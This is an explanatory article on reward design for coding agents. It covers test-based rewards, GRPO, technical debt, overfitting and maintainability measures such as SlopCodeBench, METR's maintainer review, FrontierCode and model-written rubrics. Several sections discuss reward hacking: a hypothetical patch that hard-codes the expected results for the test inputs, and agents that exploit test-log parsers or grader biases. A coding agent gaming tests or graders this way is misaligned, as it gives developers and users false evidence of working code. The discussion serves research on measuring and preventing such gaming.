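# Reward design for coding agents: task success, maintainability and overfitting

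## What a coding agent is rewarded for, and what the reward leaves out

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a software project. It opens and edits files, runs commands, reads the output, and finally submits a change to the code. The tools, prompts and control loop around the model are called its harness. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a reward function scores it. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For work on existing projects, the score usually comes from running tests when the attempt ends.

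Reward design means choosing the number that scores an agent's work during training, and it is hard for code for two reasons. First, tests check behaviour at one moment, but a project's owners also need maintainability, which means that people can understand the code later and change it easily and safely. Second, a model that trains for long on one set of tests, tasks or graders can overfit, learning things that hold only there. Overfitting looks like progress until someone measures the agent on something else.

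### How a past code change becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set out a method for building coding tasks that later collections have refined and extended. On GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, a user files an issue (a bug report or a feature request), a programmer answers with a pull request (a proposed change), and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, then ran the tests and removed any that would not install or whose tests did not check the change. This left 2,294 tasks.

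Each task starts from a commit, a saved snapshot of the project just before the historical change. The request is the text of the issue plus any comments posted before the programmer began work. A script then splits the historical change. Edits to files with words like "tests" in their path become the task's tests, and all other edits become the reference solution. The agent gets the snapshot and the request, but not the tests or the reference solution.

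The builders run the tests twice, once without the reference solution and once with it. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, and passing it is the evidence that a change does what the issue asked for. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which guards against regressions, meaning existing behaviour that a new change breaks. Because failures on these tests reveal regressions, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a larger multi-language collection, treats them as a useful training signal. In SWE-bench, a task has 9.1 fail-to-pass tests on average, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works.

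Scoring repeats the routine with the agent's patch in place of the reference patch. The scorer resets the project to the starting commit, installs it, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs all the tests. Nobody reads the code during scoring, and the task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply scores zero.

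This recipe suits bug fixes better than feature requests. If the tests call a function that does not exist yet, they crash instead of failing, and an agent that gives the function another name cannot pass them. Jimenez and colleagues threw out tasks whose first run showed import or attribute errors. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes an automated pipeline for building tasks, calls the broader pattern "error2pass" and argues from a case study that keeping such tasks makes models look weaker than they are. Human annotators also removed vague issues and overly strict tests to produce SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset, according to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026).

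### From a test result to a training signal

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of the training loop as the baseline for its own method. Each training step takes 16 tasks and runs eight rollouts on each. A verifier runs the tests on every finished patch and returns a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0. Training with this loop on 4,518 tasks from ten repositories raised the share of SWE-bench Verified that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved on the first attempt from 27.9% to 38.9%.

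A reward of 1 means little alone, since the task may have been easy. The baseline therefore compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, and its core is the group-relative advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over all rollouts on that task. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong this effect is. Every token (word fragment) the model wrote in the rollout gets the same advantage, because the whole rollout receives a single reward.

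Suppose the task is to add an export feature to an invoicing program so that users can save their invoices as a spreadsheet. The agent makes four attempts.

| Patch | What it does | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds an export function that reuses the program's existing formatting code | pass | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Copies the formatting code into a second place and exports from there | pass | 1 | +0.58 |
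| C | Recognises the invoices that occur in the tests and returns the expected file for those only | pass | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | Makes an honest attempt that gets the column order wrong | fail | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433, so each passing patch gets 0.25 / 0.433 and the failing one gets −0.75 / 0.433. (Patch C needs some way to know the test inputs. An issue that quotes the same example would do, and so would a careless setup that leaves the tests within reach.)

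The exact figures depend on the variant of the formula. Those in the table use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than the group size gives +0.50 and −1.50. Liufu and colleagues compare each rollout only with the *other* rollouts, which gives +0.58 and −1.00. A, B and C tie in every version because the reward is the formula's only input.

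Because the patches tie, the update reinforces the lines in C that check for particular invoice numbers exactly as much as the well-placed function in A. If the model already tends to copy code, patches like B appear most often in the samples and receive most of the reinforcement, and nothing in the update counteracts that tendency.

Now suppose D gets its columns right. All four rewards are 1, so every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although a reviewer could quickly rank the four patches. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which applies the same objective to agents that both edit code and operate the resulting application, states that groups that all succeed or all fail have zero advantage. As an agent gets better at passing tests, more of its groups will consist entirely of successes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that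 dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. With seven passes and one failure, the failing rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, while the seven passing rollouts all get the same advantage as one another.

Partial credit would not separate A, B and C either, because all three pass every test. It would only distinguish between patches that fail some tests, such as one that passes most of them and one that passes few. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared all-or-nothing reward with reward for the share of tests passed, and found that partial credit sped up early learning but did not improve final performance.

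### The cost that arrives after the reward

Some months after patch B is merged, a customer needs amounts with a different decimal separator. Whoever makes the change has to know that the formatting code exists twice. If they miss the copy, the printed and exported invoices will format amounts differently. This is an example of technical debt, where a change meets an immediate need but creates extra work later. Taking on technical debt can be sensible because the extra work arises only when someone has to change the code, so B was a good patch if nobody ever changes the formatting.

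Lehman's laws of software evolution, which Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady formulated from 1974 on, give a reason to expect that somebody will have to change an agent's code later. The two most relevant laws are that a program in real use must keep changing or it becomes steadily less satisfactory, and that its complexity grows as it changes unless someone works to limit it. These are empirical generalisations that have been revised several times, so "laws" is too strong a word. In 1980 Lehman limited them to programs that are part of some human activity and have to change with it. He excluded programs that an exact specification defines completely, because they only have to satisfy the specification. Benchmark tasks use programs that the laws do cover, but score them as though satisfying a specification were all they had to do.

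In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about benchmarks in general. They argue that a brittle hard-coded fix and clean, extensible code can pass the same tests, and that the difference becomes visible only when the codebase has to evolve. They also cite older literature that puts maintenance at 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost. The share surely varies from project to project, but even half of that would be a large part of the cost to leave out.

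What the designer wants from a patch is roughly

value of the feature now − extra work on every later change

and the terminal reward holds only the first part. It is tempting to describe this as discounting, the usual device in reinforcement learning for making later rewards count for less. But a discount shrinks later costs that are inside the episode, and here the episode is over before they arise. The scorer computes the number from the final code and a list of tests that someone fixed beforehand, and then the training system resets the project to the starting commit for the next attempt. No rollout begins from code that an earlier rollout left behind. The agent that wrote B never has to find both copies.

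A maintainer who reads a patch can often foresee some of the maintenance work it will create, and maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. So a designer might look for a reward that more closely matches maintainers' judgement.

### The kinds of reward in use

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts their rewards into three families by where the signal comes from.

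Tool-grounded rewards come from a deterministic check. The main check is execution, which shows whether the code compiles and passes its tests. The other is coverage, which measures how much of a program a set of inputs exercises and is useful mostly for training agents to write tests or find crashes. Reference-based rewards compare the output with a known good answer by measuring similarity in text or structure or, in search tasks, how high the right file or snippet ranks. Learned evaluators, the third family, give a preference score based on how a person, or a model substituting for one, judges qualities such as readability or usefulness.

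For resolving issues in a repository, Masud and colleagues recommend using execution as the primary reward wherever tests are available and the other signals as supplements. But they note that running a whole project's tests after every long rollout is slow and takes a lot of compute, and that a single pass-or-fail result at the end is a sparse signal. SWE-RL, one system in their survey, avoids running tests by scoring how closely a patch resembles the historical fix.

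None of these signals settles how to rank the four patches. Execution gives three of them the same score. Similarity might wrongly rank B above A if the original programmer also copied the formatting code, because B would then resemble the reference and A would not. A preference score is the most promising signal here because it could in principle rank A over B over C. However, Masud and colleagues list reward hacking and calibration drift as its typical failures, since it depends on a model whose judgements may be wrong or may shift. How to weigh such a score against the test results is a separate design problem. No signal in the survey's scheme directly measures how much work the next change will take.

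### Proxies and reward hacking

All of these rewards are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something the designer wants but cannot measure directly. Passing the tests stands in for a correct fix, and a readability score for code that people can work with. The standard warning about proxies is the popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, about monetary policy.

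Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the warning into a definition. Call an agent's whole way of behaving, including the odds with which it does one thing or another, a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

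where J is the average reward that a policy earns. Their main theorem is bleak. Over the set of all policies, a proxy escapes this only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. Over a finite list of policies, safe and non-trivial proxies always exist.

The export example shows why the finite case gives little reassurance. Suppose patch A is truly worth 1, B 0.6, C 0.1 and D nothing. If each agent always wrote the same patch, pass/fail would be safe, because it ties some patches but never reverses their ranking. But a real agent writes different patches at different times. An agent that always writes C earns an average reward of 1.0 and is worth 0.1, while one that writes A nine times in ten and D the tenth time earns 0.9 and is worth 0.9. Pass/fail therefore gives the higher reward to the agent that cheats, because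 the better agent occasionally fails.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked, since training may not find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, under which hacking occurs when optimising a proxy that initially correlated with the true reward produces a policy with lower true reward than the one training started from. By that standard, an agent that goes from failing half its tasks to solving all of them in the style of B has not hacked its reward.

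From here on, reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, a definition that falls between the two. C is a clear case. B seems to me a different kind of fault, because the user gets a working export and the reward never had a term for duplication. Catching cheats more reliably would remove C but not B.

### Four things an agent can overfit to

C also overfits to the visible tests, meaning tests whose contents the agent can read or infer. The patch works only on the invoices in those tests. A held-out test, which the agent neither sees nor trains on, exposes the problem.

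An agent can pass held-out tests on every training task and still overfit to the task collection. The reference solutions in SWE-bench edit 1.7 files and 32.8 lines on average. An agent trained only on such tasks might learn to answer every request with a small local edit, or might learn where bugs tend to occur in ten particular projects. Testing it on other projects and other types of work would help show whether it has overfit in these ways.

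An agent can overfit to its grader when a model scores patches against a rubric, a list of written criteria. If that model gives higher scores to patches with long comments, the agent learns to write long comments, and a different grader or a human reviewer would rate the patches no better. An agent could also overfit to the grader in test-based scoring. In SWE-bench, a separate parser for each repository converts the test log into a list of passes and failures, so an agent could exploit the grader without changing the tests by learning to print lines the parser misreads.

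Finally, a model can grow dependent on its training harness, including the tool names, edit commands and prompt format, and perform much worse in another. Liufu and colleagues trained in one harness, OpenHands, and evaluated in another, SWE-agent, on a different set of tasks. Their baseline's 11-point gain survived both changes, so it cannot have come entirely from habits specific to OpenHands or the training tasks. If the gain had disappeared, however, the experiment could not have shown which change was responsible.

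## Measuring maintainability from the code and from reviewers' judgement

A designer can judge a patch's maintainability as soon as the agent submits it, either by running a program that measures the code or by asking a human or model to review it. The program costs little to run and gives the same result every time, but it measures only what someone has expressed as a formula. Reviewers can consider anything about the patch, though they take time and disagree with one another.

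### Counting branches, copies and warnings

Static measures need only the source code, not a working installation of the project. The three that matter most here are cyclomatic complexity, duplication and linter warnings. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. Tools count the decision points, such as `if` statements and loops, and add one. Duplication is the share of lines that closely match lines elsewhere in the project. Linters search the code for a predefined list of patterns considered poor style or likely mistakes, and issue a warning for each match.

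Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, combine these ingredients into two scores. Structural erosion measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. The square root keeps sheer length from outweighing branching, and the cut-off comes from Radon, a common analysis tool for Python. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Orlanski and colleagues drew those patterns from agents' observed habits, from accepted good practice and from complaints on social media.

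Suppose the invoicing program from the earlier example has three functions after patch A, the one that reuses the existing formatting code.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export invoices | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| Load invoices | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Format an amount | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only the export function is above the cut-off, so erosion is 96 / 128 = 0.75. Patch B adds a second copy of the formatting function. The copy's mass of 12 is added only to the denominator, so erosion falls to 96 / 140 ≈ 0.69, which counts as an improvement. Verbosity gets worse. If both copies count as duplicates, 32 of the 121 lines are redundant, and verbosity is 0.26, compared with 0 for patch A. Orlanski and colleagues keep the two scores separate because a program can get worse on one without getting worse on the other.

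Because of the cut-off, splitting the export function into three parts with complexities of 5, 5 and 4 reduces erosion from 0.75 to zero, even though the program makes the same decisions. The split may well be an improvement if each part makes sense on its own. But erosion also falls to zero if the function is cut at arbitrary points, which makes the reader jump between three places to follow one job.

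Such scores are also hard to use on single patches. Both are ratios over a whole program, so a patch as small as the typical SWE-bench solution barely changes either of them in a large project. A designer would have to compute them over the changed functions or files, where they vary much more. A patch to a function that was already too large would then start with a bad score that its author did not cause.

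### What happens when agents extend their own code

SlopCodeBench requires agents to build on their own earlier decisions, which ordinary benchmarks don't. It has 36 handwritten problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, and the agent never sees the tests.

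In one problem, the agent builds a code-search tool. The first version handles Python files and plain text matching. The next four checkpoints add, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, matching by code structure, automatic fixes, and support for three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

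Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, each with a plain instruction to solve the specification. None of them solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. (The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, lists 14.29% for the same model, a difference of one checkpoint.) Requiring every test to pass is a harsh standard because each checkpoint repeats all the earlier tests, so an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of explicitly requested core behaviour counted.

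Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had dropped the standard library's argument parser and handled seven command-line options by hand, writing two near-identical branches for each instead of a shared helper.

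Duplication, one half of the verbosity score, grew by 96% over the runs, while the density of rule violations, the other half, grew by only 0.3%. A designer who relied on linter-style warnings alone would therefore have seen almost no decline.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, against 0.34 and 0.19 in the repositories. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories, and the typical rise per step was about a fifth of the agents'. The comparison of growth rates is less reliable than the comparison of levels, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, whereas a commit to a mature project may change very little. Erosion is also nearly the same in hobby projects with under 100 GitHub stars (0.33) as in major ones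 with over 10,000 (0.37), which is a little worrying for the measure. Stars measure popularity rather than maintainability, but one might have expected a larger difference.

Part of the gap also comes from the prompt. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a prompt that lists habits of verbosity and over-engineering to avoid. With it, GPT 5.5's average erosion dropped from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity dropped from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. Another prompt, which made the agent write a plan before coding, had smaller effects. Both prompts lowered GPT 5.5's strict solve rate, from 14.8% to 9.2% with the list of habits and to 8.2% with the plan. Across the three models, the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

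The prompts mostly did not change the rate of decline, which stayed at about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT 5.4 with the list of habits was the one exception, and its code improved from start to end. A plausible explanation is that the instructions affect how an agent writes new code, and at the first checkpoint all of the code is new. Later, the agent mainly has to decide where a feature should go. The easiest place is usually another branch in the function that already handles something similar, and a list of wordy habits to avoid does not encourage the agent to restructure that function. The experiment does not isolate this cause, but the explanation is consistent with duplication growing while hardly any new rule violations appeared.

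None of this yet establishes that erosion makes later work harder. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues checked how well each measure predicts results at the next checkpoint. Erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the next pass rate, effectively zero, and 0.167 with the next checkpoint's cost. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Changing the complexity cut-off or the weight given to length did not make erosion a useful predictor. The problems have at most eight checkpoints, so any harm might appear later, but static metrics mostly fail to predict later trouble in other research as well.

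### Giving agents and people the same jobs

A cleaner comparison would have agents and human programmers make the same changes to the same projects. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) describe such a study in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* but have not yet reported results. Their paper is a registered report, meaning they published the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

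Coppola and colleagues plan to take resolved issues from a dataset of 450 mature open-source projects, using only commits from before 2021 so that the human versions contain no AI-written code. For each issue, they will restore the project to its state before the fix and give an agent the issue text but no access to the project's history. Three models, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5, will run in the same harness. Analysis tools will then compute 110 maintainability metrics for the agent's version and the human's. They expect technical debt to grow faster from release to release in the agents' versions.

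The design's most ambitious goal is to estimate how a project would have evolved under an agent, but the agent always starts from code that people wrote. To make the estimate, Coppola and colleagues will add up the differences from the individual fixes and apply the total to the project's recorded metrics, which assumes that each fix adds its debt independently. If bad code does harm mainly by making the next change worse, the sum will miss that harm. Coppola and colleagues call the result a first-order approximation. SlopCodeBench measures how debt compounds, but has no human working on the same tasks.

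Using old commits could also hide differences between agents and humans. Models have probably trained on many of these projects, including the historical fixes, and an agent that partly remembers the human solution will write code more like it than it would on new work. This would make any difference that is still found more convincing, and a finding of no difference less so.

### Checks written for a single task

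General metrics apply the same formula to every project, but a designer could also write a structural check for one task. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 21 small C++ projects. Each project has a tempting shortcut and a sounder way to make the requested change. After the ordinary tests run, a hidden check looks for signs of the shortcut.

In one task, the agent extends an addition function to handle integers, then two kinds of decimal number, then very large integers. In 17 of 23 combinations of model and setup, the agent wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. The check required a single template, a C++ construct that covers all types with one definition. Every version passed the tests. Erosion would not have distinguished the two designs either, because it is zero in both, as each copy is one line with no branches.

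Across all tasks, 64 of 483 attempts (13.3%) passed every test but failed the structural check. About 36% passed both, so more than a quarter of the attempts with working code had the wrong structure. The agents did worst on tasks that required them to avoid unnecessary dependencies between modules, with a success rate of 4.3%.

These checks come closer than a general formula to what a maintainer would care about in a given change. But someone has to write each one by hand, and each reflects its author's opinion. For example, four one-line functions that add numbers are readable, and many programmers would leave them alone until they had to support a fifth type. The checks can also be brittle. One detects a duplicated parser partly by searching for a function called `ParseInlineFilter`, so an agent that happened to choose another name would avoid that part of the check.

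### What maintainers refuse

The obvious way to find out whether a project's owners would accept a piece of code is to ask them. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers did not know who or what had written each patch.

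Of the 296 patches, 265 had already passed the benchmark's tests. METR sent the other 31 for review to check whether the tests reject good work, and found that this happened on only 1 of the 27 issues those patches covered. In its main analysis, METR therefore assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR divided each model's merge rate by this rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. After this correction, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

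The correction is based on few patches. With 47 reviews, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The model with 34% accepted could therefore have a corrected rate between 42% and 62%. A gap of 24 points would probably remain, but its exact size is uncertain.

METR also found that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. It treats this as weak evidence. The difference is not significant at the 5% level, and it shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only the models that led the field at their release are included.

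The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal: the patch did not really solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example too wordy or out of line with the project's standards. Only the last reason concerns maintainability in the narrow sense. The other two are correctness failures that the tests missed, so better tests alone would close part of the gap. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of accepted patches hardly changed, but many more patches had only quality problems instead of failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

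METR's most important caveat is that the agents had one attempt and could not revise it. A human contributor usually gets comments and fixes the patch, and many of the refused patches may have needed only a small correction. So METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to remove many of the quality problems. This caveat matters less for designing rewards than for forecasting what agents can do, because a training rollout also normally ends with one unreviewed patch.

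Other differences from real review worked both for and against the agents. The maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, the issues were old, and they might have recognised some of the human patches. But METR removed leftover debugging files and told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. All the agents' patches came from a single harness and from models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

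Maintainers review patches far too slowly to supply the reward. The training loop described earlier produces 128 patches per step, so in less than three steps it would produce as many as METR's whole study covered. If the reward depended on one maintainer's yes or no, about a third of the human patches that a project had actually merged would earn nothing. The maintainers' finer ratings were steadier, with around 85% of the human patches rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. A graded score is probably less affected by the reviewer's mood than a yes-or-no verdict.

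### Writing a maintainer's judgement down in advance

Maintainers can also state their standards once for each task, so that a program and a model can apply them to any number of patches. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark on this idea. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark grades patches on six qualities, using different kinds of checks for different qualities.

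| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs tests; on open-ended tasks, a model first adapts them to the names and wording the agent chose |
| No regressions; clean build and style checks | Runs a command, which must finish without an error |
| Useful tests | Runs the agent's own tests on the *original* code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits the files and the number of lines a patch may change; sometimes a model also checks where the changes fall |
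| Code quality | A model grades the patch against a written criterion |

If one of the agent's tests passes before the bug is fixed, it cannot be testing the fix. A program can check for this without any judgement.

Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, such as a point of style. The blockers act as a gate, so a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it satisfies.

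A patch's score can depend heavily on whether a criterion is a blocker or a non-blocker. Suppose a maintainer of the invoicing program writes the criterion "reuses the existing formatting code". Patch B would score somewhat below patch A if the criterion were a non-blocker, but if it were a blocker, B would score zero, the same as patch D, whose export has its columns in the wrong order.

One FrontierCode example shows how fine these distinctions get. The task, from a C++ project, is to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to standard error, and to use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings span several lines, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the helper. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly to standard error. The output is identical today, but if somebody later changes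 the helper to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these messages will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

No test of present behaviour could catch this, and neither could measures of complexity or duplication, since the two versions have the same branches and nearly the same lines. Catching it requires a reader to consider what a later programmer might do to the helper. The criterion is a blocker, so the patch gets zero for it. That seems severe for a problem a reviewer would normally settle with a one-line comment, and again the agent gets no chance to respond.

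At the launch on 8 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7% and Kimi K2.6, the best open model, 3.8%. These are average scores under the weighted rule, not shares of patches that a maintainer would merge. Each model is shown at its best reasoning setting.

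Lu and colleagues worked hard to make the rubrics reliable. Each author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a valid but unusual one to see whether the rubric would wrongly reject it. They also wrote four solutions intended to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to test whether the score distinguishes good solutions from better ones. Cognition claims a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, but outsiders cannot easily check this because it keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them.

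The obvious obstacle to training with such rubrics is the expert time they require. At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours. Covering the 4,518 tasks in the training run described earlier would take about 180,000 hours.

### Letting a model write the rubric

A model can write a rubric with far less effort than a maintainer can. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent first explores the repository, reading the relevant code and tracing where other parts of the program call it. It then writes a list of criteria, each with a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The criteria cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating and needlessly sweeping changes, and whether it is likely to run correctly. Another model marks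 each criterion as met or not, without needing to run the code, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

The criteria are more specific when the model writing them can look at the repository. The same model named the class and file to change when it had access, but without access it wrote only that a patch should modify "the kbd role implementation file". Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics by having a small model, Qwen3-32B, write 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified and then submitting the one with the highest rubric score. This solved 40.6% of the tasks, compared with 22.6% for a random choice and 51.4% for a perfect one. Rubrics written from the issue text alone did 4 percentage points worse.

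The scores also agree fairly well with the tests. The ROC-AUC was 0.886, which means that a random passing patch gets a higher rubric score than a random failing one about 89% of the time. But this figure pools patches from different tasks, and group-relative training depends on ranking patches for the *same* task. The selection experiment is the better guide to that ranking. In it, the rubrics closed a little over 60% of the gap between random and perfect choice.

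But agreement with tests is an odd way to validate a measure of quality, because a rubric that always agreed with the tests would add nothing to them. The interesting cases are patches that pass the tests but still get a low score. One such patch, for the plotting library Matplotlib, stopped a crash caused by a missing component by returning an empty placeholder, but didn't fix the reason the component was missing.

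Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5, rather than human reviewers, to sort disagreements of this kind from a sample of 100 tasks. GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubrics' objections to working patches as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classed the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the issue. The human-written fixes also lost points under rubrics by Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring 0.82 on average, mainly because their edits were in a different place from the one the rubric specified.

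Rubrics cost little enough to use in training. Each cost about $0.25 to write and $0.003 to apply, so writing them for 4,518 tasks would cost around $1,100. The grading was also repeatable. When the grader marked the same criterion five times, its answers differed for only 2% of the criteria, although a grader can also make the same mistake five times. Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics only to choose between finished patches and left training on them to future work. An agent in training would have thousands of attempts in which to learn what the grader scores highly.

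### Learning a quality score from past commits

A reward model skips the written criteria and produces a score directly. Its developers train it on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. In the usual Bradley–Terry formulation, the model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that the first is better is

P(first better) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until the better answer usually comes out ahead.

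In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained such models on more than 350,000 pairs of code samples in eight programming languages. The pairs cover five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. A short instruction specifies which criterion the model should apply. On held-out pairs for readability and maintainability, their largest model chose the better version 87.6% of the time. The best earlier model in their comparison scored 75.5%, and guessing would give 50%.

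Those percentages depend on how accurate the labels are. Of the 1,499 test pairs for this criterion, 1,371 come from GitHub commits in which a programmer changed a single file, apparently to improve its style. The version after the commit is labelled as the better one. Paul and colleagues used several language models to check that each change had a single, clear purpose, and kept only commits that a project had merged and not reverted. The labels are reasonable indirect evidence of what programmers prefer, but nobody rated the two versions side by side. Paul and colleagues also collected most of their training data in the same way, from other repositories and earlier years. Some of the 12-point lead over earlier models may therefore come from training on similar commits rather than from a better ability to judge how easy code is to change.

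Training on several criteria together worked better than training on one. A mid-sized version trained only on the readability pairs reached 71.1% on that criterion, while the same model trained on all five criteria reached 86.1%. Model size made the most difference on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that other researchers had altered to mislead a judge. The largest model was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the language, and the smallest 50% to 53%, which is about chance. That test measured correctness, and there is no equivalent figure for readability.

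Scoring a patch this way needs no test environment or rubric, but a model trained to compare two versions of a single file has had little chance to learn to detect duplication across files, which matters for maintainability. If patch B puts its copy of the formatting code in a new file, that file may be tidy even though the same code already exists in another file.

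## Measuring maintainability by how later changes fare

The most direct way to find out whether code is easy to change is to change it. An evaluator of the invoicing program can ask a second agent to change the decimal separator, without waiting for a customer to request it. The evaluator runs the agent several times with patch A in place and several times with patch B, then compares how often it succeeds. This requires no complexity formula or rubric, and it captures anything in the code that affects the next change, including things nobody thought to measure.

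Several benchmarks already make agents build on earlier code. They differ in how well they separate the effect of that code from everything else that makes a later task hard.

### Scores over a long sequence of changes

Chen and colleagues built the benchmark SWE-CI from 100 pairs of snapshots in the histories of 68 Python projects. The two snapshots in a pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents start from the earlier snapshot and have up to 20 rounds to pass the tests of the later one. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent implements them in the code from the previous round.

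The score after each round is the normalised change. If n(c) is the number of tests that code c passes, c₀ is the starting code and c* is the target, then

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀)) if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) otherwise

Suppose a project passes 100 tests at the start and 150 at the target. Code that passes 120 scores 0.4, and code that passes only 80 scores −0.2. EvoScore is a weighted average of these values over N rounds:

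EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, with i running from 1 to N

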